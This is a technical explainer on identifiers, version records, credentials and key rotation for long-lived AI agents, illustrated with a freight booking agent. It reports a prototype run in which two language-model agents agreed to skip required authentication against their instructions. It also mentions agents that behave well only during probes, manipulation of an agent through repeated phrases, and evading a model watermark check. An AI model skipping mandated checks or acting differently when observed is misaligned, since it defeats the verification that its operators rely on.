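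A configuration hash doesn't cover the behavior of the outside services an agent connects to. If the agent looks up port charges through a service that starts returning wrong prices, the service's address in the configuration stays the same, so the hash does too. The hash also doesn't cover malicious messages that reach the agent from outside.

Memory is even harder to handle. The booking agent's records change every day, and so would a hash that included them. If the firm leaves them out, somebody may be able to change the agent's behavior through its memory without changing the hash. Suzuki cites a case in which users kept repeating a phrase to an agent until it began to echo them. Suzuki's design would reject a direct overwrite of the agent's state, but not a gradual change through valid inputs.

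### Agents that share a hash

A hash of the weights can't identify an agent on its own, because many agents use the same model. If the freight firm and a rival both download the same release, their agents have the same hash, but the terminal must not give one firm the other's credit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* therefore calls the model hash a partial identifier, useful for grouping agents from one release, and uses the DID to tell them apart. BAID distinguishes them by including the user and a name.

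Suzuki's agents avoid the problem as long as each has its own key. In a simulation of 500 pairs of networks with different keys, the two networks in every pair diverged by more than Suzuki's preset threshold. A control pair with the same key did not diverge at all, so this method can't distinguish two copies of one agent either.

### Hosted models

A firm that rents access to a model doesn't have the weights, so it can't hash them. Only the supplier can attest to them, and it would have to do so in a form the firm could give the terminal with each booking.

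Suppliers may have reason to refuse to attest to every change, because doing so would reveal when they switched number formats or moved customers to a cheaper model. Without such an attestation, the terminal has to look for changes in the agent's behavior, for example with behavioral fingerprints, which compare measurements such as response time and refusal rate over time.

### When a new system should need a new name

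Strict binding suits an agent that nobody is supposed to change. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a regulator allows only version 2.1 of a model to operate in a financial market. Any other version should lose access, even if the change was harmless, because the regulator has not approved it. If the identifier contained the hash, other versions would be blocked without anyone having to remember to check a separate field, provided the operator could also prove which version was running.

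The booking agent is different because the firm will probably update it many times in 400 days. The terminal has good reason to let the payment history carry over even when its trust in unsupervised bookings doesn't. It can keep the identifier tied to the firm and ask for the hash separately, perhaps in a version certificate. Under the contract, the terminal could then review every booking above five containers for two weeks after a change of model. If the firm uses a hosted model and can't supply a hash, the terminal could make that review permanent or charge for the extra risk.

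## Keeping one identifier while recording each version

The terminal needs the agent's payment history to carry over after an update, and it needs to know when an update has happened. A two-level scheme can meet both needs. The upper level is an identifier that stays with the agent for life. The lower level is a list of versions, each with a date, a signature and a description of what the agent consisted of from then on. On day 90, the identifier stays the same and the list gains one entry.

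The firm should only add to the list. If it kept a single "current model" field and overwrote it on day 90, an investigator on day 200 might blame the new model for a double booking on day 60. In *SoulAuth*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a general requirement for long-lived agents that later changes must not alter which identity a past event belongs to. They acknowledge that their own software does not yet fully meet this requirement.

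### A new certificate for every software change

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) builds both levels on domain names. It is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on October 15, 2026, and has no standing as a standard. But GoDaddy, which sells domain names, launched a production alpha of its ANS registry on October 31, 2025, according to Courtney's *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport*.

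Under ANS, the booking agent's name might be ans://v1.0.0.booking.freight.example. The domain at the end is permanent, and the version number in the middle changes. On day 90 the process would run as follows:

1. The firm chooses a new version number, say 1.1.0, and creates a key pair for it.
2. A registration authority checks again that the firm controls the domain.
3. The authority obtains an identity certificate linking the new key to the new versioned name. The domain's ordinary website certificate stays as it was.
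4. The authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a public log.

Every change to the code or configuration, even a one-line fix, requires a new version, so the design includes a developer tool that reduces the work to a single command. If version 1.1.0 makes bad bookings and the firm wants to return to its old model, the firm registers the old software as 1.1.1 and revokes 1.1.0, and the log shows both changes.

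The log is hard to rewrite because its operator regularly signs one hash computed from all the entries. In a log of a million entries, a chain of 20 hashes is enough to prove that a particular entry is included. Anyone who saved the signed hash on day 90 can detect a later deletion. A company that ran both the registration authority and the log could still forge new entries, so Courtney and colleagues propose also publishing the signed hash on an independent ledger, where others could detect backdating.

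When the agent connects to the terminal, it presents its identity certificate. The terminal reads the version from the certificate, looks up the log entry and checks that the two match. A rating service can attach the agent's payment history to the domain, so the history carries over from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0. The authority also watches for changes of control. If the buyer on day 240 registers a version of the agent under its own provider number, the authority must revoke the seller's registration.

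The sources disagree about how long an old version stays valid. In GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*, which describes an earlier form of the design, the old identity certificate is void immediately. Courtney allows 24 to 72 hours, and the Internet-Draft lets both versions stay active with no deadline. An overlap helps the agent finish open bookings, but the terminal then has to check the version on each connection because it can't assume the newest one is in use.

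### Does anything prove which version is running?

According to the Internet-Draft, all this proves "which version was declared and when". Nothing in the protocol proves which version is running.

Gold, the most thorough of its three levels of checking, combines the website certificate, a matching fingerprint in the domain's records and the log entry. *ans-verify 0.1.1*, a software library for these checks, compares fingerprints, names and registration status. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, the registry's monitoring service checks domain records and the hash of the agent's published description against the registration. None of these checks examines the program or the model.

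The draft's sample log entry contains the version number, the domain, the company, the certificate fingerprints and some dates, but no model name or hash of the code or weights. An operator may publish a list of its software components alongside the entry, but in the draft's example the operator itself vouches for that list.

Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires the supplier to register a new version, but if it doesn't, its certificate stays valid and every check still passes. Courtney claims in his article, though not in the draft, that auditors can prove which code version handled a transaction. They can prove only which version's key signed it. If the supplier ran the new model with the key for version 1.0.0, the auditors would identify the wrong software. Trusted hardware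 and zero-knowledge proofs could help prove which code ran, but the draft leaves them to future work.

A log of declarations is still useful. An honest firm's update reaches the terminal without anyone having to remember to send an email. If the model supplier's invoices show that a dishonest firm switched models on day 90, the terminal can use the log in a later dispute to show that the firm kept declaring version 1.0.0. But the log records only the filing date, so a firm that switches on day 90 and registers on day 110 gets an entry for day 110.

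### Identity as lineage, memory and code

Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents (RIPA), Zhao and Zhao's architecture that treats the model as replaceable, mostly covers what happens inside the operator's systems. Copying an agent's files to two servers gives both copies the same name, so in addition to a stable name, RIPA requires a lineage (a traceable history of versions) and a record of who may continue that lineage.

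RIPA treats the booking agent's possible changes differently:

- A new model or host is a migration, which creates no new version of the identity record or the body (the code, prompts, tools and policies).
- A new prompt or tool creates a new body revision in the same lineage.
- A second copy started from the same saved state shares the lineage, but the two can't both act as the sole successor.
- A copy that somebody else governs independently is a new agent.

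The model is therefore not part of the version history that defines the agent. If the terminal received only the identity and body versions on day 90, it would detect no change, so a record for counterparties also needs to include the model.

A valid migration has to satisfy six invariants:

| Invariant | What it requires when the firm replaces the model |
|---|---|
| Identity and lineage | The agent keeps its identity record and traceable history |
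| Memory | Past bookings and open jobs carry over, with no silent reset |
| Body | The code, prompts and tools stay at the same revision, unless the firm separately authorizes a change |
| Authority | At most one cooperating copy may act as the continuing agent |
| Capability | The firm can see any ability the agent has gained or lost, such as access to a booking tool |
| Self-description | The name of the new model or host does not replace the agent's own |

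The firm would carry out the migration in six steps:

1. **Quiesce and fence.** It stops new work and raises a counter, so that software following the rules rejects commands from the old copy.
2. **Checkpoint.** It saves the versions of the identity, body and memory, together with unfinished bookings.
3. **Validate.** It checks the hashes and history, and confirms that the new setup has the abilities the agent needs.
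4. **Bind.** It connects the agent to the new model and any new services or credentials.
5. **Rehydrate.** It loads the saved state and opens fresh sessions.
6. **Verify and resume.** It runs health checks, gives the new copy authority, settles any action whose outcome is unclear and restarts the open jobs.

### Model swaps with Enoch

Zhao and Zhao tried this on Enoch, the prototype mentioned earlier that switched from Codex to Claude. Enoch had real long-term memory, and the evidence that its state survived is matching hashes and 22 preserved task numbers. It had no unfinished work during the moves.

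In a separate test of unfinished work, an agent on a laptop tidied four records, saved the result and paused. Its continuation on a desktop resumed the task with the same requested model and computed the correct totals.

The Muse tests changed the system mid-task. Codex added three numbers, Muse multiplied the subtotal, and Codex then recalled the result. After one qualification run, all five round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five control runs that stayed on the original setup. In a further run, Zhao and Zhao killed the process waiting for Muse's answer. The task resumed from its checkpoint, the software rejected a reply carrying the old request number, and the log recorded one completion. In all seven runs that moved an agent to Muse and back, the copies left behind would not restart.

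This is decent evidence that saved state can survive a change of model, but weak evidence about judgment, because models have little room to behave differently when adding and multiplying a few numbers. An operator also relayed the messages to Muse by hand. Zhao and Zhao had no independent confirmation of which model answered through Codex and did not know which model Muse used.

Two untested cases matter for the booking agent. First, no live run changed the runtime and the body together, although a firm that replaces its model will often rewrite the prompts to suit it. Second, the lock against duplicates works only on copies that cooperate, so it would not stop the thief on day 150, who has a working key and would ignore the firm's counter.

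### A permanent identifier with no view on behavior

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from October 2026 intended as experimental, separates the two levels completely. Each agent receives a permanent identifier made of "id-" and twenty random consonants in groups of five, with no company name, domain or version. Contrary to ANS, Drake rejects domain names for this purpose because their ownership can lapse.

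The registry's record holds the identifier, the agent's status, its current registrar, the enrollment date, and its current and past keys. It may also show when control last changed. It must not contain the operator's contact details or the agent's capabilities, certifications or reputation. Drake states that an identity in this system implies nothing about the agent's model, behavior or safety. Other services can publish claims about these properties and link them to the identifier.

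The record would therefore show nothing for day 90. The registry supplies the upper level, and the version list has to come from the firm or a separate service. Separating the two protects the identifier from disputes about the new model's quality, but the terminal has to find and trust another source for the versions, which the registry does not require the firm to provide.

At its two strongest assurance levels, the registry makes it harder to abandon a bad record by requiring a separate physical security chip or token for each identity. Nobody can reuse that device for another identity, even after the agent retires. A lower level allows software keys, which don't provide this protection. Anyone who loses their last working key permanently loses control of the identifier.

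All the implementations Drake lists are his own. The registrar is in beta. The reference registry's standard interface supports creating and checking identities but not yet key changes.

### Which changes end the identifier

The next table compares four choices for the booking agent. An operator-bound identifier depends on the firm's owner record, a weights-bound one on a hash of the weights, and a code-bound one on a hash of the program and its configuration. "Agent copied" means someone starts a second copy with the same files and key. The table assumes the operator reports changes truthfully, either voluntarily or because it must supply a proof.

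| Change | Operator-bound | Weights-bound | Code-bound | Durable identifier with version record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replaced | Survives. The terminal learns nothing | Ends. The terminal learns that the weights changed | Survives if the model runs on a remote server, and the terminal learns nothing. Ends if the hash covers the weights | Survives. A dated entry gives the old and new models |
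| Prompt or tools changed | Survives. The terminal learns nothing | Survives. The terminal learns nothing | Ends. The terminal learns that something changed, but not what | Survives. An entry shows which part changed |
| Host changed | Survives. The terminal learns nothing | Survives. The terminal learns nothing | Usually survives. The terminal learns nothing unless the configuration names the host | Survives. The terminal learns of the move if entries cover hosting |
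| Key stolen | Survives if the firm can authorize a new key. The terminal learns of the theft at revocation | Same, unless the weights come from the key, in which case it ends | Same, but a thief running other software fails any proof of the program | Same, and a dated entry helps the terminal sort earlier signatures |
| Service sold | Ends, or continues under a new owner record. The terminal learns who now owes the money | Survives. The terminal learns nothing | Survives if the hash covers only the program. Ends if the identifier includes the owner | Survives if the firm authorizes the transfer. An entry names the buyer |
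| Agent copied | Both copies share it. The terminal learns nothing | Both copies share it. The terminal learns of the copy only if the firm declares it |

The last column is the best default for an agent that its operator updates often, because it is the only one in which the identifier survives every legitimate change and the terminal can still learn about each change. Its weakness is that it assumes truthful reporting. Strict binding is better for an agent that must never change.

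With an operator-bound identifier, the terminal would have no reason to resume its manual checks on day 90. A weights-bound identifier would cause the credit account to lapse that day, and somebody would have to transfer the payment history by hand.

With a version record, the terminal keeps the account open and its software detects the new entry. The terminal can then start the two-week review of bookings above five containers without changing the credit limit. If mistakes accumulate after day 90, both companies can see which version the firm had declared at the time.

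### What a version entry should contain

None of the three designs specifies everything the terminal would want. A fuller entry for day 90, assuming the firm had changed nothing since day 1, could look like this:

| Field | Entry for day 90 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Same as on day 1 | Anyone, by looking it up |
| Sequence | Entry 2, with the hash of entry 1 | Anyone who has both entries |
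| Dates | Filed on day 90, in service from day 90 | The log's operator can confirm the filing. The date in service needs access to the firm's systems |
| Operator | The freight firm and its LEI | The terminal, using GLEIF and its own contract |
| Model | Supplier and exact version, plus a hash if the firm has the weights | The supplier, or anyone with the weights file. Only attestation or a proof of execution shows what ran |
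| Instructions and tools | A separate hash for each, both unchanged | An auditor who receives the files. The terminal can see only whether a hash changed |
| Software and host | Unchanged | The cloud provider, or attestation hardware |
| Memory | Carried over in full | An auditor with access to the stored records |
| Running copies | One | The host. The terminal can count copies only if each has its own key or label |
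| Signing key | Unchanged | Anyone, by sending the agent a random number to sign |
| Tests before release | Names of the tests, with results | Whoever ran them, or anyone able to repeat them |
| Signatures | The firm's and the log's | Anyone with the public keys |

Separate fields are more useful than a version number because the operator chooses the number and could move from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 for either a corrected typo or a different model. With separate fields, the terminal's software can compare entry 2 with entry 1 and request a review only when the model, instructions or tools have changed.

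Hashes in a public log can also reveal secrets. A rival could guess likely credit rules, hash each guess and look for a match in the log, so the firm should add a secret random string to short files before hashing them. The firm would give an auditor the string along with the file.

The model field is the hardest to get right when the firm rents its model, because the supplier may change the weights without telling the firm. Zhao and Zhao recorded the model names their software requested or reported and stated that nobody had independently confirmed them. The firm could likewise mark the model as "requested" until the supplier signs a statement of what it served.

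## Giving an agent a decentralized identifier and credentials

Only the firm vouches for most fields in the day-90 version entry unless someone else signs a statement confirming them. DIDs and verifiable credentials give outsiders a standard way to sign such statements. The terminal can check a credential's signature without contacting the issuer.

### Creating the keys and the DID document

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two key pairs. The firm keeps an administrative key for changing the identity record, and the agent's software signs its daily messages with an operational key. A thief who copies the operational key on day 150 can sign bookings but can't rewrite the record.

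The firm also has to choose a DID method, which sets where the DID document is stored and how to find it. Vouched's *Identity, Delegation & Proofs* compares two methods. Under did:key, software computes the DID from the public key, so a new key means a new DID. This method suits tests and short-lived agents. Under did:web, the document is a file on the operator's website, and the operator can put a new key in it. Other methods store the document on a blockchain or similar ledger. An agent meant to last 400 days needs a method that lets it keep its DID when its key changes.

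With did:web, the booking agent's document could look like this (the key is shortened):

```json
{
  "@context": ["https://www.w3.org/ns/did/v1",
               "https://w3id.org/security/multikey/v1"],
  "id": "did:web:booking.freight.example",
  "controller": "did:web:freight.example",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:booking.freight.example#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:booking.freight.example",
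    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6MkwW8j3..."
  }],
  "authentication": ["did:web:booking.freight.example#key-1"],
  "assertionMethod": ["did:web:booking.freight.example#key-1"],
  "service": [{
    "id": "did:web:booking.freight.example#bookings",
    "type": "AgentMessaging",
    "serviceEndpoint": "https://booking.freight.example/api"
  }]
}
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| @context | Lists the vocabularies that define the other field names |
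| id | The agent's DID, under which the terminal keeps the credit account |
| controller | The DID of the firm, which has authority over this document |
| verificationMethod | The agent's public key, with a name for it and its type |
| authentication | Names the key that proves the terminal is talking to this agent |
| assertionMethod | Names the key that may sign lasting statements, such as a credential for a helper |
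| service | The address for booking messages |

None of these fields describes the model, so the document can stay the same on day 90.

Finding the document from the DID is called resolution. Here the terminal's software turns the DID into a web address and downloads the document. *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v0.3* (Sabadello and Zagidulin, 2026), which was still a W3C Working Draft in April 2026, specifies the general procedure. With did:web, anyone who can edit the firm's website can replace the agent's key, so the firm has to guard its web server as carefully as an administrative key.

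### Obtaining and presenting credentials

In AgentDID, the agent sends an issuer a signed list of claims, and the issuer checks each one. It asks the firm named as the agent's creator to confirm this, sends test requests to the tools, and runs benchmarks. To check the model, it gives the agent a new prompt and looks for a statistical watermark that the claimed model leaves in its text.

The watermark check seems easy to get around, since an agent running a different model could forward the prompt to the watermarked model and return its answer. Xu and colleagues report no test of the check. The issuer in their prototype fills in a template with the agent's DID and signs it.

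When the booking agent contacts the terminal, the two go through these steps:

1. The terminal sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The agent returns a presentation, which contains its credentials and the random number, and signs it with its operational key.
3. The terminal resolves the DID, checks the signature against the listed key and compares the random number. A presentation recorded last week would fail.
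4. It confirms that each credential is about this DID, that the issuer's signature is valid and that the issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers.
5. It checks the expiry dates and whether any issuer has revoked a credential.

Xu and colleagues describe the expiry check but no revocation check. A common way to add one is a status list. The issuer publishes a signed list with one bit per credential and flips a credential's bit to revoke it. The terminal downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which agent the terminal is checking.

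Step 4 depends most on human judgment. Anyone can create a DID and issue credentials, so the terminal has to decide which issuers to trust about insurance or safety tests.

### A prototype in which the language model ran the steps

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, Technische Universität Berlin, 2025) describes a simulation of two organizations with two agents each. A new agent started with a basic credential that identified it only as an agent of its organization. It used this to get a more detailed credential, covering such things as its role or permissions, from its organization's issuing agent. Agents from the two organizations then authenticated each other over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. Language models decided the order of these steps. A public test ledger run by the Province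 of British Columbia held the DID documents.

Ordinary code handled signing and verification, but the prompt described the procedure in English and the model decided what to send and when. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues chose this design partly because a model can read credentials written in free text, so organizations would not have to agree on a fixed format first.

The evaluation ran each organization's credential process 100 times per model and the cross-organization process 10 times per model, using OpenAI models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families. Agents using GPT-4.1 nearly always completed the cross-organization process and one of the two credential processes. They often failed the other credential process, although the prompts were largely identical. One cause was a difference in how the software connected the models to their tools.

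Some agents asked again for data they already had, or waited indefinitely after authenticating. Sometimes a model misspelled an attribute or dropped a field while passing on a credential, so the signature no longer matched. These failures waste time but don't let an impostor in, since the verifier rejects a damaged credential.

In a more serious failure, an agent failed to authenticate itself. Both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough and issued the credential, against their instructions.

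That happened once in at least 840 runs, but nobody was trying to provoke it. A fraudster writing to the terminal's agent would try, and could keep trying. Newer models would probably damage fewer credentials, but it is still unwise to rely on a model for a check that it can be persuaded to skip.

Ordinary code would also be faster. Ledger lookups and cryptographic work took less than 1% of the total time, and most of the rest was spent waiting for the models. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the exchange of credentials into code and leave the model to start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret free-text claims. They don't settle who should decide which issuers are trustworthy, but they suggest adapting the European Union's system of official lists.

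### Checking the agent's current state

A credential from day 1 doesn't show whether the agent is working properly on day 91. After authentication, AgentDID therefore adds two checks.

The readiness probe gives the agent a small task with new input, such as summarizing a text, looking up the date and computing a hash. A correct answer shows that the server is up, the model responds and the tools work. A slow answer suggests that the agent is overloaded.

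For the context check, both sides hash their records of the conversation, and the agent signs its hash. If the hashes differ, one side has lost or altered part of the record. This could catch a booking agent that restarted halfway through a negotiation and forgot the agreed dates. A match is weaker evidence, because software can hash a stored transcript that the model never reads.

Neither check would reveal the change on day 90, since the old and new models can presumably both summarize a paragraph. The probe also can't detect an agent that behaves well during the probe and carelessly afterwards.

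Xu and colleagues tested the whole procedure on an Ethereum test network with between 1 and 50 pairs of agents working at once. It took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. Roughly half of that was authentication, which mostly meant waiting for the blockchain. Throughput rose from 0.07 completed procedures per second with one pair to 3.25 with 50. Xu and colleagues want to support millions of agents, but the test doesn't show the system's limit because 50 pairs did not overload it. Registering a DID took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 on the main Ethereum network at average prices for the year to November 2025.

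The terminal could afford 13.5 seconds at the start of a session, but probably not before every booking.

### KYA-OS and other efforts in late 2026

Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) is, despite its name, a specification for agents' identities, permissions and signed records. Vouched, an identity verification company, developed it and donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group, in March 2026, according to *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. Vouched announced version 1.0.0 about four months later. DIF planned a version 1.2 for later in the year, according to *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026), and in September *DIF Newsletter #65* (2026) listed the project under commercial prototyping and practical implementations. KYA-OS is a published DIF specification, but not a W3C or IETF standard.

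KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. Level 1 uses existing login systems, Level 2 adds full DID checks, delegation credentials and revocation, and Level 3 adds lifecycle management and permanent audit records. An agent that "supports KYA-OS" may therefore not use DIDs at all, so the terminal should ask the supplier which level the agent meets.

Under KYA-OS, an agent needs both a recognized identity and a delegation before it is allowed to do anything. The delegation is a credential in which a person or organization grants the agent specific permissions until a certain date. For each request, the agent signs a new proof that works only once and typically expires after five minutes.

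Vouched admits two gaps in its product. Under the specification, only an agent may generate or hold its private key, but Vouched does both for the agents it hosts. The product also checks only the last delegation in a chain, so it would miss the revocation of an earlier one.

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) calls identity and delegation the least settled layers of agent technology. Edwards runs two companies in this business, but his download figures from November don't favor DIDs. The most-used identity effort is Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, which uses neither DIDs nor verifiable credentials. It identifies the agent making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what it may do.

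Other groups have produced less so far. CoSAI, a coalition for AI security, was still developing its ODIS standard at an August 28 working session, which included two live demonstrations. W3C's Agent Declaration and Assurance Community Group is a public discussion group that does not necessarily represent W3C's views. Kasselman (2026) and co-authors submitted an Internet-Draft on agent authentication to the IETF in June, and that version expired on December 3.

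### One identity for many running copies

In a busy week, the firm runs two copies of the booking agent. If they share a key, revoking it stops both. The firm can instead keep one long-lived identity for the agent and give each copy its own key and a short-lived credential.

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, describes such a scheme in an individual Internet-Draft that expires on January 5, 2027. It uses OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service, rather than DIDs. For the booking agent, it would work like this:

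1. The firm's control software starts copy A with its own key pair.
2. An attester, usually the same control software, signs a short-lived statement with copy A's identifier and public key. It may also name the model.
3. Copy A gives the statement to an authorization server and proves that it holds the private key.
4. The server issues an access token that names both the agent and copy A, and that works only with copy A's key.

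The terminal can then add up the bookings of both copies against one credit limit. If copy A starts reserving slots at random, the terminal can block it and keep dealing with copy B. Copy A keeps its identifier when the firm moves it to another server and changes its key. If copy A starts a helper, the helper's token names both of them, so the terminal can tell which copy started it.

All of this depends on an honest attester. If the attester gives both copies the same identifier, the terminal counts them as one, and the authorization server can't detect the mistake.

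DIDs allow the same arrangement if the agent's main key signs a delegation to each copy. KYA-OS requires that a delegated permission never exceed the one it came from, and that revoking a delegation also cancel every delegation below it. Neither rule stops the firm from delegating the full credit limit to each copy. To keep the combined total within a $50,000 limit, the firm could give copy A $30,000 and copy B $20,000, or the terminal could keep a running total.

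### Which credentials should outlive an update

On day 91, all the agent's credentials may still pass the terminal's checks, including one from an evaluator who tested only the old model. A useful rule is for the terminal to keep accepting a credential only if its issuer would sign the same statement about the updated agent without checking anything new.

| Credential | What the issuer vouched for | After the new model on day 90 |
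|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The firm controls this agent | Stays valid. The sale on day 240 ends it |
| Cargo insurance | The insurer covers the firm's bookings | Stays valid unless the policy has a condition about software changes |
| Data protection certificate | The firm handles personal data properly | Stays valid if the data goes to the same places. Needs review if the new model sends it to another supplier |
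| Tool access | The agent can use the terminal's booking system | Needs a quick repeat of the test |
| Safety evaluation | The old model passed certain tests | Lapses until the evaluator has tested the new model |
| Spending authority | An officer of the firm let the agent commit up to $50,000 | Needs a fresh decision by the officer |

Saucier's *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors* distinguishes the agent that a DID identifies from the company that controls it and from whoever it acts for. This distinction explains much of the table, where credentials about the company usually remain valid after a change of model but those about what the agent can do usually don't.

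Spending authority needs separate treatment because it records a decision rather than a fact. The officer set the $50,000 limit knowing how the old model had behaved, and may well choose the same limit for the new one. But if the authority carries over automatically, nobody has decided to trust the new model with the money, and if it lapses at midnight, the agent stops booking. The firm should therefore have the officer sign a new authorization before day 90 that takes effect at the switch.

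An outside evaluator may never hear about the update, so it can include in the credential the hash of the entry for the version it tested. Once the firm files entry 2, the terminal can detect that the evaluation covers entry 1 and stop relying on it, without the evaluator having to revoke anything. This only works if the firm files the entry, so the credential also needs an expiry date.

Under strict matching, correcting a typo in the instructions could void a safety evaluation that took weeks. To avoid this, the evaluator could review the edit and sign a short extension, or tie the credential only to the parts that matter for its tests. AgentDID can miss model changes because it treats the base model as a stable attribute of the agent. If the issuer certified the model on day 1 for a year, the credential would still pass on day 91, even if the model had changed.

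### Short expiry or a revocation list

Even if everyone follows the rule, the terminal may keep accepting an outdated claim for a while. How long depends on whether it relies on expiry dates or revocation.

In McGuinness's worked example, the attester's statement is valid for 5 minutes and the access token for 30. If the attester signs a statement naming the old model just before the firm switches, Copy A can exchange it for a token up to 5 minutes later and use the token for another 30, so the exposure window is at most 35 minutes.

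With a revocation list, the window is the time the issuer takes to learn of the change and update the list, plus the age of the terminal's copy. Suppose the evaluator takes 2 hours to do both, and the terminal downloads the list once a day. The next table is for an agent that makes 12 bookings an hour, day and night.

| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Bookings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 5-minute statement and 30-minute token | 35 minutes | 7 |
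| Revocation list, checked before every booking | 2 hours | 24 |
| Revocation list, downloaded once a day | 26 hours | 312 |
| 90-day credential issued the day before the update, with no revocation check | 89 days | 25,632 |

The 35-minute window depends on the attester naming the new model as soon as the firm switches. McGuinness requires this, but the server can't detect a violation. The window also grows if the server renews tokens without asking for a new statement, so he recommends asking for one whenever it matters which model is running.

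Short expiry works best for the credentials of running copies, because the firm's own software can renew them every few minutes. But if that software fails, the credentials soon expire and the agent can't book anything. A revocation list suits safety evaluations and insurance, whose issuers have no reason to sign a new statement every half hour. The terminal must decide in advance what to do when it can't reach the list. It could accept small bookings using yesterday's list and hold large ones. Issuers could also send an alert when something changes, and the OpenID Foundation has approved final specifications for sharing security information in real time.

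Short expiry helps much less after the theft on day 150. If the stolen key is the one the agent uses to obtain new credentials, the thief can keep renewing them until the firm revokes that key.

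## Changing keys without changing the identifier

Revoking the stolen key only helps if the thief can't replace it first. In the simplest scheme, the current key authorizes its own replacement. The firm uses key 1 to sign a notice to everyone that key 2 replaces it, and the terminal checks the signature and updates its records. But on day 150 the thief also has key 1 and can sign a notice naming a key that only the thief holds. If that notice reaches the terminal first, the terminal stops accepting the firm's key. The thief then has the identifier, its payment history and its credit account, and every key change on record has a valid signature.

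This weakness exists in current designs. *The did:webvh DID Method* (Curran, Jordan and colleagues) describes a web-hosted DID with a signed history. A key from the previous entry authorizes the next entry unless the operator turns on a stronger option.

A separate administrative key, as in AgentDID, keeps the power to change keys away from the software that signs bookings. But the administrative key has to sign every change, and each use gives somebody another chance to steal it. DIF's *KID0005*, a commentary on one key-management design, points out that the operator may then need a higher key to authorize replacing the administrative key, and another above that.

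### Committing to the next key in advance

Pre-rotation avoids this chain of ever-higher keys. The firm decides what its next key will be before anyone has a chance to steal the current one:

1. On day 1 the firm creates keys 1 and 2. It publishes public key 1 and the hash of public key 2, and locks key 2 away.
2. To rotate, it publishes public key 2 and the hash of a new public key 3, and signs this message with private key 2.
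3. The terminal hashes public key 2 and compares the result with the hash from day 1. If they match and the signature is valid, it accepts key 2 and saves the hash of key 3.

A thief with only key 1 fails at step 3 because the thief cannot make a key that produces the saved hash. Each key can authorize only one change, so once the firm is using key 2 daily, only key 3 can authorize the next one.

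The hash of key 3 has to be in the same message that reveals key 2. If the firm sent it a week later, a thief who had copied key 2 in the meantime could send a different hash first.

Publishing public key 2 openly on day 1 would also stop the thief on day 150. The hash adds protection against an attacker who can work out private keys from public ones, which a large quantum computer might make possible.

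### KERI's log of key events

Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) is a complete identity system built on pre-rotation. Its designer, Samuel Smith, published the first version as *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design* (Smith, 2019). The Trust over IP Foundation (ToIP), an industry group, publishes the current text, *KERI specification*, version 1.1. GLEIF's vLEI system runs on KERI.

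A KERI identifier is self-certifying: anyone can compute it from the signed record that created it, so no registry has to vouch for the link between them. The operator keeps a key event log, a signed, hash-linked history of the identifier's creation and key changes. The log has three basic kinds of event: inception events create the identifier, rotation events change its keys, and interaction events record other data without changing the keys.

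ToIP gives an example with one of each. The table shortens each key and hash to its first four characters.

| | Event 0: inception | Event 1: interaction | Event 2: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | EPR7 | EPR7 | EPR7 |
| Hash of this event | EPR7 | EDeC | EJOn |
| Hash of the previous event | None | EPR7 | EDeC |
| Signing keys | DBFi, DG-Y, DGIA | Unchanged | DLv9, DCx3, DO0P |
| Signatures needed | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
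| Hashes of the next keys | ELeF, ENY9, EGyJ | Unchanged | EA8_, EERS, EAEz |
| Witness receipts needed | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Other data recorded | None | Approval of a second identifier | Approval of that identifier's key change |

The identifier is the hash of event 0. Because the event contains the identifier, the software fills that field with placeholder characters, computes the hash and then replaces the placeholders with the result. The hash covers the signing keys, the hashes of the next keys and the list of witnesses (servers that confirm events), so changing any of these would produce a different identifier.

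Event 1 approves a second identifier by recording the hash of the event that created it. KERI calls this hash a seal. On day 90, an interaction event in the booking agent's log could similarly include a seal for the new model's version entry.

Event 2 reveals three new public keys, whose hashes event 0 listed. It also drops one witness and adds two. The identifier is still EPR7, although all three signing keys have changed.

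Every rotation has to satisfy two thresholds: one that the previous inception or rotation event set for the keys it committed to, and one that the new event sets for the keys that will sign from now on. In this example both thresholds apply to the same three keys, so two signatures satisfy both. An operator can also use different keys for each threshold, or give some keys more weight than others.

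### How a verifier checks the log

Suppose the terminal receives the log and a booking request. Its software goes through these steps:

1. It puts the placeholder characters back into the inception event, hashes the event and checks that the result is the agent's identifier.
2. It checks that enough of the listed keys signed the inception event. It saves the signing keys, the hashes of the next keys, the thresholds and the witness list.
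3. For each later event, it checks that the sequence number is one higher than the last and that the event contains the previous event's hash.
4. For an interaction event, it checks the signatures against the saved signing keys.
5. For a rotation event, it hashes the newly revealed keys and looks for the results among the saved hashes. It then checks that the signatures satisfy both thresholds.
6. It checks that enough witnesses have signed receipts for each event, including the inception event.
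7. It compares each event with any version it has already accepted at the same sequence number, and normally rejects a different version.
8. If a rotation passes, it replaces the saved keys, hashes and thresholds and updates the witness list. An empty list of next hashes means that the operator has abandoned the identifier, and the software accepts no further events.
9. It checks the signature on the booking request against the signing keys it has now saved.

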